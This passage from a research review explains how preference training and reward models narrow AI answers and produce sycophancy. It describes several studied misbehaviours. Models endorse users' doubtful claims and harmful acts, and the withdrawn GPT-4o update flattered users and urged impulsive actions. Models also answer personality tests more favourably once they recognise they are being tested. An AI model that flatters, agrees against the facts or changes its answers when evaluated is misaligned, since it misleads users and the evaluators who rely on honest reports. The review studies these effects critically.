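Later work supports the general lean but does not settle its cause. Shor and colleagues' simulations of voters had larger errors for Republicans, which fits the same pattern. Bhatia and colleagues, however, traced models' stances mainly to instruction tuning. OpinionQA cannot separate the effects of supervised training from those of reinforcement learning, because its tuned models had been through one or both.

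### One score for people who disagree

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Developers fit the reward model by making the choices in the data as probable as possible. If a share s of raters chose A, the best fit is the one for which the formula gives exactly s, so

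r(A) − r(B) = ln(s / (1 − s))

For a 60/40 split, the gap is ln 1.5, or 0.405.

The reward gap between A and B depends only on the share of choices that go to A. It is 0.405 if raters are split into two camps, with 60 per cent firmly for A and 40 per cent firmly for B. It is also 0.405 if every rater has the same weak preference and picks A six times out of ten. Because the reward model gives both cases the same score, later training cannot reflect the difference between them.

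Some developers reduce the disagreement further by taking a majority vote among several raters for each pair. If 60 per cent of the population prefers A and 40 per cent prefers B, a vote among three randomly chosen raters picks A 64.8 per cent of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the recorded preference is stronger than the real one. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on majority votes. Part of that advantage could come from having more data, since keeping every rating gave them about three times as many examples.

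With more than two possible answers, the highest score does not necessarily go to the most popular opinion. Suppose a model can support a policy, oppose it or discuss both sides, and raters rank the three replies like this:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Support | Balanced | Oppose |
| 35% | Oppose | Balanced | Support |
| 25% | Balanced | Support | Oppose |

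Although the fewest people rank the balanced reply first, it gets the highest score because 60 per cent of raters prefer it to support and 65 per cent prefer it to opposition. If raters see each pair equally often, its fitted score is 0.28 above that of support and 0.76 above that of opposition. Siththaranjan and colleagues, cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), showed that combining the preferences of raters with different criteria in this way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that rewards options for ranking fairly high with many voters. This may be one reason assistants so often discuss both sides of a question even when most people favour one.

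Reward models also have to score answers that people like equally well. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a slogan or a metaphor, and had 25 people rate each answer. Most preference datasets have only a few raters per answer. The scores of six leading reward models matched the average human rating less well when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. Language models acting as judges showed the same weakness.

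Some of that drop is unavoidable. When answers have nearly equal ratings, the differences between their averages are small and partly due to chance, so even a good reward model's scores would correlate with them less. But the drop still matters for training, because a reward model has to score every answer, and if it scores one of two equally good answers slightly higher, training treats the difference as a preference.

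### How a small gap in scores becomes a near-certain answer

Training a model only to get the highest average score would remove all variety from its answers. The average score is Σ π(y) r(y), where π(y) is the probability of answer y and r(y) is its score, and it is highest when the best-scoring answer has a probability of 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse onto a single answer to this objective, whereas other researchers have often blamed weak regularisation or too little exploration during training.

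To limit the change, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. For a single prompt, training then maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before preference training, KL measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so at the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This requires r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) to be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

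π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one multiplied by exp(r(y) / β). DPO aims at a solution of the same form.

For two answers, Z cancels out:

π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose the model starts by giving A and B equally often, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A. At β = 1, the ratio of A to B becomes exp(0.405) = 1.5, so the model gives A 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters' split. At β = 0.1, the ratio becomes exp(4.05), or about 58, and the model gives A 98 per cent of the time. The table shows how often a model with the same even start would give A for other splits and values of β.

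| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The effect of training depends on the gap in scores divided by β, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. In the example with three replies, a model that starts from equal probabilities would give the balanced reply about 94 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, although only a quarter of raters put it first. If a judge model picked A 95 per cent of the time, the gap would be 2.94, and the trained model would give A 95 per cent of the time even at β = 1, whatever share of people prefer it.

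Preference training can also reverse the starting model's tendency if β is low enough. If the model initially gives A only 20 per cent of the time, training on the 60/40 preference raises that to 27 per cent at β = 1 and to 94 per cent at β = 0.1.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents it as proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer that had some probability before training still has some afterwards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) that the same objective often causes collapse, because probability ratios grow exponentially with differences in score. Both points are mathematically correct, but the second matters more in practice. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues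 use as an example of a weak penalty, the answer that 40 per cent of raters preferred would keep a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷⁶.

Developers usually apply the penalty relative to the instruction-tuned model, whose range of answers has already narrowed. The penalty therefore keeps the new model near that narrower range and does not restore the variety of the base model.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran until no further improvement was possible. Real training usually stops earlier and generalises from a limited number of comparisons, so it need not reach these extremes. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, for example, one method with such a penalty barely changed one of the models. The formula shows the direction of the pressure and how steeply it rises as β falls, but not how far training has moved a particular assistant.

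### Familiar answers as a tie-breaker

The calculation so far assumes that raters respond only to what an answer says. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favour text that feels familiar, because people find it easier to read and tend to like what they have met before. They call this typicality bias. As a measure of familiarity, they use the probability that a base model gives to the text, since a base model has learned which phrasings are common. The reward is then

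r(y) = u(y) + α ln π₀(y)

where u(y) is the real usefulness of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which doesn't affect the result.) Putting this into the formula for the best solution gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y) / β)

The bias raises the model's original probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. If two answers are equally useful and the model initially gives them 60 and 40 per cent of the time, an exponent of 2 changes the split to 69 and 31, and an exponent of 6 changes it to 92 and 8. This can happen even if no rater has an opinion on the subject, as long as raters find the usual answer slightly more pleasant to read.

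Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias using HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

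This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show that they favour it because it is familiar. Two equally correct answers can differ in how clear or well organised they are, and a base model may well give the clearer one a higher probability. Some of the measured bias could therefore be a reasonable preference for good writing.

The size of the effect is also hard to work out from these estimates. Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token, but the exponent in the formula applies to the probability of the whole answer. If their measure is an average over tokens, an α of 0.57 corresponds to only 0.0057 on the total for a 100-token answer. With β at 0.1, the exponent would then be 1.06 rather than 6.7, and a 60/40 split would barely change. Neither exponent is a reliable forecast, because helpfulness ratings are also on a different scale from a reward model's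 scores. But they are far enough apart that the bias could be either a major or a minor cause of narrowing.

Zhang and colleagues argue that biased ratings would narrow a model's answers even if the reward model and the training were perfect, so they consider their explanation more fundamental than those based on the algorithm. GX-Chen and colleagues hold that the training objective produces the narrowing, whichever algorithm developers use. The two explanations use the same formula and are compatible, but they lead to different predictions when answers are equally good.

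Without typicality bias, training leaves the ratio between two equally scored answers unchanged at any value of β. If the model gave them 90 and 10 per cent of the time before training, it still does afterwards. GX-Chen and colleagues regard this as a problem in its own right, because relaxing the penalty never helps a good answer that was rare before training. With typicality bias and an exponent of 2, the same split would become about 99 and 1 per cent. When scores differ, the answer raters prefer becomes more likely even if it was rare at the start, whereas typicality bias favours whichever answer was already common.

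In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, training on pairs that always preferred the same side could overturn a model's stance, so score gaps can outweigh the starting model's tendencies. In standard datasets, both answers usually take the same position, so the score gap between opinions is close to zero and typicality can influence the outcome more. A direct test would be to train a model on questions that split raters evenly and check whether the answers that were already common became more common.

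The training objective is a more secure explanation than typicality bias, because the amplification follows mathematically whenever scores differ and the penalty is weak. Typicality bias depends on a correlation that is real but of uncertain size. Zhang and colleagues also use this bias to justify a remedy, asking the model for several answers with their probabilities.

### How much variety models lose in practice

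In an early study, Robert Kirk and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind PRISM, found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both among several summaries of one text and across different texts. According to Skobelev and colleagues, the same team found no meaningful difference in variety on instruction-following tasks. The loss therefore depends on the task, and results from one kind of task may not hold for opinions.

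Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether preference training makes simulated people more alike. They compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. One model in each pair had preference training, and the other nominally did not. In four of the five pairs, the preferences came from other models.

In one task, real and simulated people chose the colour that best fits each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and each answered twice. If choices differ more between people than between one person's two answers, the people have different associations and are not just guessing. On a scale based on this comparison, the human participants scored 15.82, and every model scored far lower. Preference training lowered the score by a further 0.495 points on average. This effect is statistically clear but is only about 3 per cent of the human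 score, so most of the variety was missing even without preference training.

In the second task, the simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that the group held more than one concept of each. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training reduced it in the models by 0.079 on average, a larger effect relative to the human figures than in the first task. Most models scored lower than people, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. The researchers suggest that developers may have paid special attention to political subjects, but they did not test this.

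Some of the pairs did not isolate the effect of preference training. The Llama pair compared a base model with one that had both instruction tuning and preference training. Openchat, which served as a model without preference training, had already been through a form of reinforcement learning. Gemma-Instruct was also treated as a model without preference training, but Google had used RLHF on it, which could explain why the Gemma pair was the main exception to the pattern. These flaws probably make the measured effect too small in some pairs and too large in others.

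Skobelev and colleagues compared language models with real survey respondents by measuring how often two independent answers to the same question are identical. For a population split 60/40, the probability is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. For a model that gives one of the answers 98 per cent of the time, it is about 0.96, or 1.8 times as high. They tested four small tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families on three surveys, including the World Values Survey. For three of the four models, identical answers were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as common as among people. This is about as uniform as the formula would allow with a weak penalty. However, the comparison covers all of alignment tuning, so it cannot show how much of the excess came from preference training.

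### Similar answers from different models

If one assistant gives narrow answers, a researcher could restore variety by combining several, but only if different models settle on different answers. Jiang and colleagues tested whether they do with 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, collecting 50 answers to each from 25 models. They compared the answers by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1.

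When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

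Answers to the same request naturally share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so these scores would exceed the 0.1 to 0.2 found between answers to unrelated requests even if the ideas differed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured the similarity between answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. A typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

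Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the claim that the metaphors about time form two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. They had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2 per cent mentioned a river and 3.3 per cent mentioned weaving. In a newer set of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5 per cent mentioned a river, and the rest included fires, trains and pickpockets. These figures show one dominant metaphor rather than two groups, so answers to this request were even more uniform than the original claim implied. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so this example overstates the general pattern.

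Preference training could produce this convergence. If developers start from similar models and use similar raters or judges, the formula leads each of them to the same favourite answer. Shared web text or training one model on another's output could also produce it. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, and their experiments do not compare models before and after preference training. Whatever the cause, someone who adds more assistants to a simulated survey may get more copies of the dominant answer instead of the missing ones.

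No one yet knows whether the models' answers to these requests vary less than people's. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a large group of human writers might also choose that comparison very often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of the requests, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

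## Why models agree with users and give socially approved answers

The raters who supply preference data may favour an answer because it agrees with them or because it sounds good. A model trained on their choices may then side with the user, agree with any statement in a survey, or describe itself flatteringly. All three tendencies shift the average answer, but they can have different causes, and researchers need different tests to detect them.

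### Telling the three tendencies apart

| Tendency | Example prompt | Sign of the tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | "I think the answer is B", placed before a question whose correct answer is C | The answer changes to match the user's view |
| Acquiescence | "Immigration is good for the country. Agree or disagree?", then the same statement with "bad" | The model agrees with both statements |
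| Social desirability | "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake. True or false?" | The model claims virtues that hardly anyone has without exception |

The last example is from the Marlowe–Crowne scale of 1960, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) lists among the standard tests. Human respondents also present themselves favorably and say yes too readily, so an exact simulation of a survey would reproduce some of both tendencies. Sycophancy is different, because a survey question doesn't normally reveal what the person asking it thinks.

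A single reply often fits more than one tendency. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) sent 333 opinions about atheism, climate change, feminism and abortion to five chatbots, all now old. On average, the chatbots agreed 3.02 times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.63 to 6.22. But 199 opinions were in favour of the cause and only 134 were against it. A chatbot that always took the progressive side would have a ratio of 1.49 even with no tendency to agree, which is close to the lowest result but about half the average. The experiment also cannot separate sycophancy from acquiescence, because each message was both a statement and the user's own opinion.

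### How often models side with users compared with people

Some agreement is reasonable, so researchers need a standard for how much is too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used human replies as the standard for 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. A language model judged whether each reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate is the share of approving replies among those that took a clear side.

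In replies to 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's conduct 39 per cent of the time. The models' rate was 48 per cent higher on average, but the published wording leaves unclear whether that means 58 per cent (48 per cent more than 39) or 87 per cent (48 percentage points more). The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying about when a document was sent.

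The technology news site The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because of how the team chose the posts. Anyone who sometimes disagreed with the forum would score above zero, including many of its own members. A stronger test would retell each conflict from the other person's side and count how often a model clears both people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in the preprint of the same paper that the human replies came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, and probably reflect American norms. Ordinary friends may be more supportive than either group, so the gap between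 models and the general public could be smaller. Still, the models' rate of 51 per cent is too high to be occasional disagreement, since a large group of readers had reached a clear verdict on these posts.

Newer models differ widely in how often they agree with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a doubtful claim. They counted agreement as inappropriate only if the claim called for correction or qualification. The rate ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent across 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with some Claude models close to zero. The way developers make assistants therefore doesn't always produce strong sycophancy. The messages were unusually tempting, so the rates don't show how often models agree inappropriately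 in everyday use.

Information about the user also affects how often models agree. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The models also agreed more with users who sounded closed to disagreement (34.2 per cent on average, without a profile) than with those who sounded open to it (14.0 per cent).

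### How a liking for agreement enters the reward

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with the raters' preferences. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then used these features to predict which answer raters chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

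If raters chose the agreeing answer 56 per cent of the time and the two answers differed in no other way, a model that started out agreeing half the time would, under the reward formula with β = 0.1, end up agreeing 92 per cent of the time. In real data, other qualities can outweigh agreement.

Sharma and colleagues tested this on 266 common misconceptions, using the reward model used to train Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45 per cent of the time. This was a severe test, because the team had picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts.

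Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise text that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers sampled several answers from an older model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, these mistakes became less common. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so the reward model cannot have been its only source.

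Raters prefer agreeable answers partly because they prefer correct ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in three preference datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user had a valid point. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether raters reward unjustified agreement therefore seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

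Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising a reward makes agreement more common. Let p be the share of a model's answers that agree with a mistaken user before training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the rest. At the best solution, the share changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

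Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀, even if agreeing answers score worse on average. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 0.5. The agreeing answers average only 0.05. But at β = 0.1, m₁ is 15.7 and m₀ is 2.7, so a model that agreed 20 per cent of the time would end up agreeing 59 per cent of the time. A few high-scoring agreeing answers can therefore make agreement more common, and a developer who compared only the average scores would miss the problem.

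When language models do the rating, the instructions they follow can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for each. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained a small Llama model on each set of instructions and on a set that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the original instructions and 36.9 per cent with the opposite ones, and it was higher with the original instructions for all 20 values. The effect is small, given that the values were chosen to produce it, and for 20 randomly chosen values the differences went in both directions.

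### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, a change to the reward made OpenAI's GPT-4o visibly sycophantic. OpenAI released the update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

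A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes, including some to memory and training data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because those users had responded well.

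An experiment by Cheng and colleagues, reported in a 2025 preprint, helps to explain why users' approval was a poor safeguard against sycophancy. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After eight rounds, users of the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than the other users did, and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's answers about 9 per cent higher in quality.

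The GPT-4o case is good evidence that direct user feedback can increase sycophancy, but it was not a controlled experiment because several changes took effect together. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The case also does not show that preference training always increases sycophancy, since OpenAI says the original reward had been limiting it.

### Whether base models already agree with users

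If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, base models should show little of it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount conflicting early results in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same behaviour in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction tuning made it stronger. But that year the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated part of the 2022 test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

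A base model may agree with a user without being sycophantic. In the test by Perez and colleagues, the user gives a short biography and then asks for an opinion. After a conservative's biography, a base model may predict a conservative opinion because the same person could be writing the answer. Persona prompts rely on the same ability to predict a person's opinions from a description.

Yao and colleagues argue that earlier studies also measured two different behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 models from five families, including base and tuned versions, and inserted claims such as "I think the answer is B". For each question, they calculated

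gap = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

and called the amount by which the claim reduced the gap the push. The suggestion can win only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If a model gives its own answer 80 per cent and the suggested one 10 per cent, the gap is 2.1. At 98 and 1 per cent, it is 4.6. A push of 3 would be enough to change the first answer but not the second. Tuned models usually start with larger gaps, so they can change their answers less often even when a claim moves them just as much.

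Claims in the prompt shifted every base model's answers, and a professor's claim shifted them more than an unreliable stranger's. Tuning mostly kept this order, and in 196 of 200 comparisons between two kinds of claim, the same kind had more effect on both the base model and its tuned version. This supports the view that deference to a claim begins in pretraining. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of OLMo 2 in which the effect of a suggested answer appeared within the first few billion tokens. But deference does not explain all of the effect, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had at least half as much effect as the professor's claim.

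The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues used the message "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no alternative. The three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers. The released tuned models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they held most firmly. In the Tulu 3 family, models dropped correct answers most often after instruction tuning, and preference training reduced this. In the OLMo 2 family, the tendency increased at every stage. Base models may keep an answer partly because they tend to repeat text already in the prompt, so keeping it does not necessarily show that they are independent of the user's opinion.

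*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests to track sycophancy in three model families through training. The first measures how often a model drops a correct answer after an objection. The second measures how often it shares the opinion of a user who has described their beliefs, and a score of 50 per cent is neutral. The third scores advice for excessive validation, vagueness and acceptance of the user's assumptions. The table gives the sycophancy scores in per cent.

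| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
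| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The base models' high scores for objections may be compatible with Yao and colleagues' findings, because the objections were different. The objections in this test escalated from simple disagreement to justifications and citations, which gives a base model new claims to follow. When Yao and colleagues named an alternative answer in their objection, Tulu 3's base model, Llama 3.1, also changed about half of its correct answers.

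Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause. Models already had at least 92 per cent of their later sycophancy score before it began, and it raised the score in only four of nine cases. The 92 per cent exaggerates the role of instruction tuning, because it includes whatever the base model already had. On opinions, Tulu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and instruction tuning still accounted for most of that increase (12.7 points, or 64 per cent). On advice, all three models changed far more before preference training than during it.

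The team also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates answers that agree with the user from those that don't, then scored training examples by how strongly they pointed in that direction. In each of the three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from instruction tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But in all three, the preferred answers in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones, which fits the earlier finding about raters.

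It is hard to rule out preference training completely as a cause, for two reasons. First, the assistants that wrote many of the instruction examples had themselves been through preference training, so these models could have learned to agree by imitating them. Second, the largest late increase, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on opinions, came during reinforcement learning. The language model that scored conversations at that stage may have given agreeable replies higher scores, but no one has tested this.

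### Favourable answers on personality tests

A model can also move towards approved answers when the user has expressed no opinion. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. They varied the number of questions per prompt and started a new session for every batch. With 20 questions per prompt instead of one, GPT-4's scores moved towards the favourable end of all five traits, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average.

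The table shows these scores on a scale from 1 to 5, along with later results for GPT-5 and a human sample from *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*. The GPT-5 and human scores come from a different questionnaire, so they are comparable only with each other.

| Trait | GPT-4, 1 question per prompt | GPT-4, 20 questions per prompt | GPT-5 | People |
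|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognising that they are taking a personality test. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source of the questions with more than 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for PaLM 2 and 45 per cent for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a test had about the same effect as showing it five questions, even when the prompt contained only one question. Rewording the questions or changing their order or the sampling temperature made little difference.

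Another possible explanation is that a longer questionnaire prompts GPT-4 to answer as the character it has learned, a helpful, calm and conscientious assistant. Its scores would then become more favourable without any attempt to make a good impression. Its scores for single questions were mostly near the middle of the scale, which is a natural choice for an assistant that treats questions about its personality as inapplicable.

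A growing tendency to say yes explains only part of the shift. The shift was 1.15 standard deviations when the team worded every item so that agreement meant more of the trait, and 0.54 when agreement meant less of it. If the two tendencies simply add up, the move towards favourable traits accounts for the average of these shifts, about 0.85, and the tendency to say yes accounts for the difference between them. This estimate is rough because the reversed items contained negations, which models may handle differently.

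The shift varied widely between models. Moving from one question per prompt to ten changed the scores by 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Both Llama models had been through preference training, so preference training does not produce a large shift by itself. The study did not compare base models with their tuned versions, and the cause of the shift remains unknown.

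GPT-5 still scores favourably on conscientiousness (about 1.6 human standard deviations above people) and neuroticism (about 1.1 below), but it is about level with people on extraversion. The later study did not vary the number of questions, so it cannot show whether GPT-5 describes itself this way only in tests. It also reports much smaller standard deviations for GPT-5 than for people (0.16 compared with 0.73 on conscientiousness), but GPT-5's figure measures variation across 20 tests of one model rather than differences between individuals.

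## Why tuned models predict approved conduct better than actual conduct

A model that describes itself favourably or agrees too readily with its user may also overestimate how sensibly people behave. This matters to researchers who use models in place of experimental subjects, because people in experiments bluff, take revenge and turn down money. Tests with games and gambles suggest that alignment tuning moves a model's predictions towards conduct that people approve of, which makes them more accurate where people mostly behave that way and less accurate where they don't.

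### How people should choose and how they do choose

A normative account sets out how people should choose, and a descriptive account sets out how they do choose. The two differ in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the sum (Teo, 2026, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*).

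"Normative" can mean the choice that game theory recommends to someone who wants the largest payoff, or the choice that most people would approve of. The two can conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Game theory therefore recommends defecting in a single game, while many people would approve of cooperating. Teo cites a study by Brookins and DeBacker in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time and people 37 per cent, so the model erred towards approved conduct and away from the game-theoretic solution. This result fits poorly with Teo's own theory that models reproduce the textbook solution and lack only the human departures from it.

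Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people write, including accounts of quarrels, bluffs and bad bets, while preference training rewards it for answers that raters like. A rater comparing two replies about an unfair offer may well prefer the calmer one, even if they would have rejected the offer in anger. The model then learns what raters approve of, which can differ from what they would do.

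### Predicting decisions in repeated games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) is the largest test of this idea. It compared 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and a tuned version from the same developer, on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions by people in four families of repeated games.

| Game | What the person decides | Human decisions | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
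|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a share of a sum that may lose value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy a product after a seller's message about it | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or deal with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
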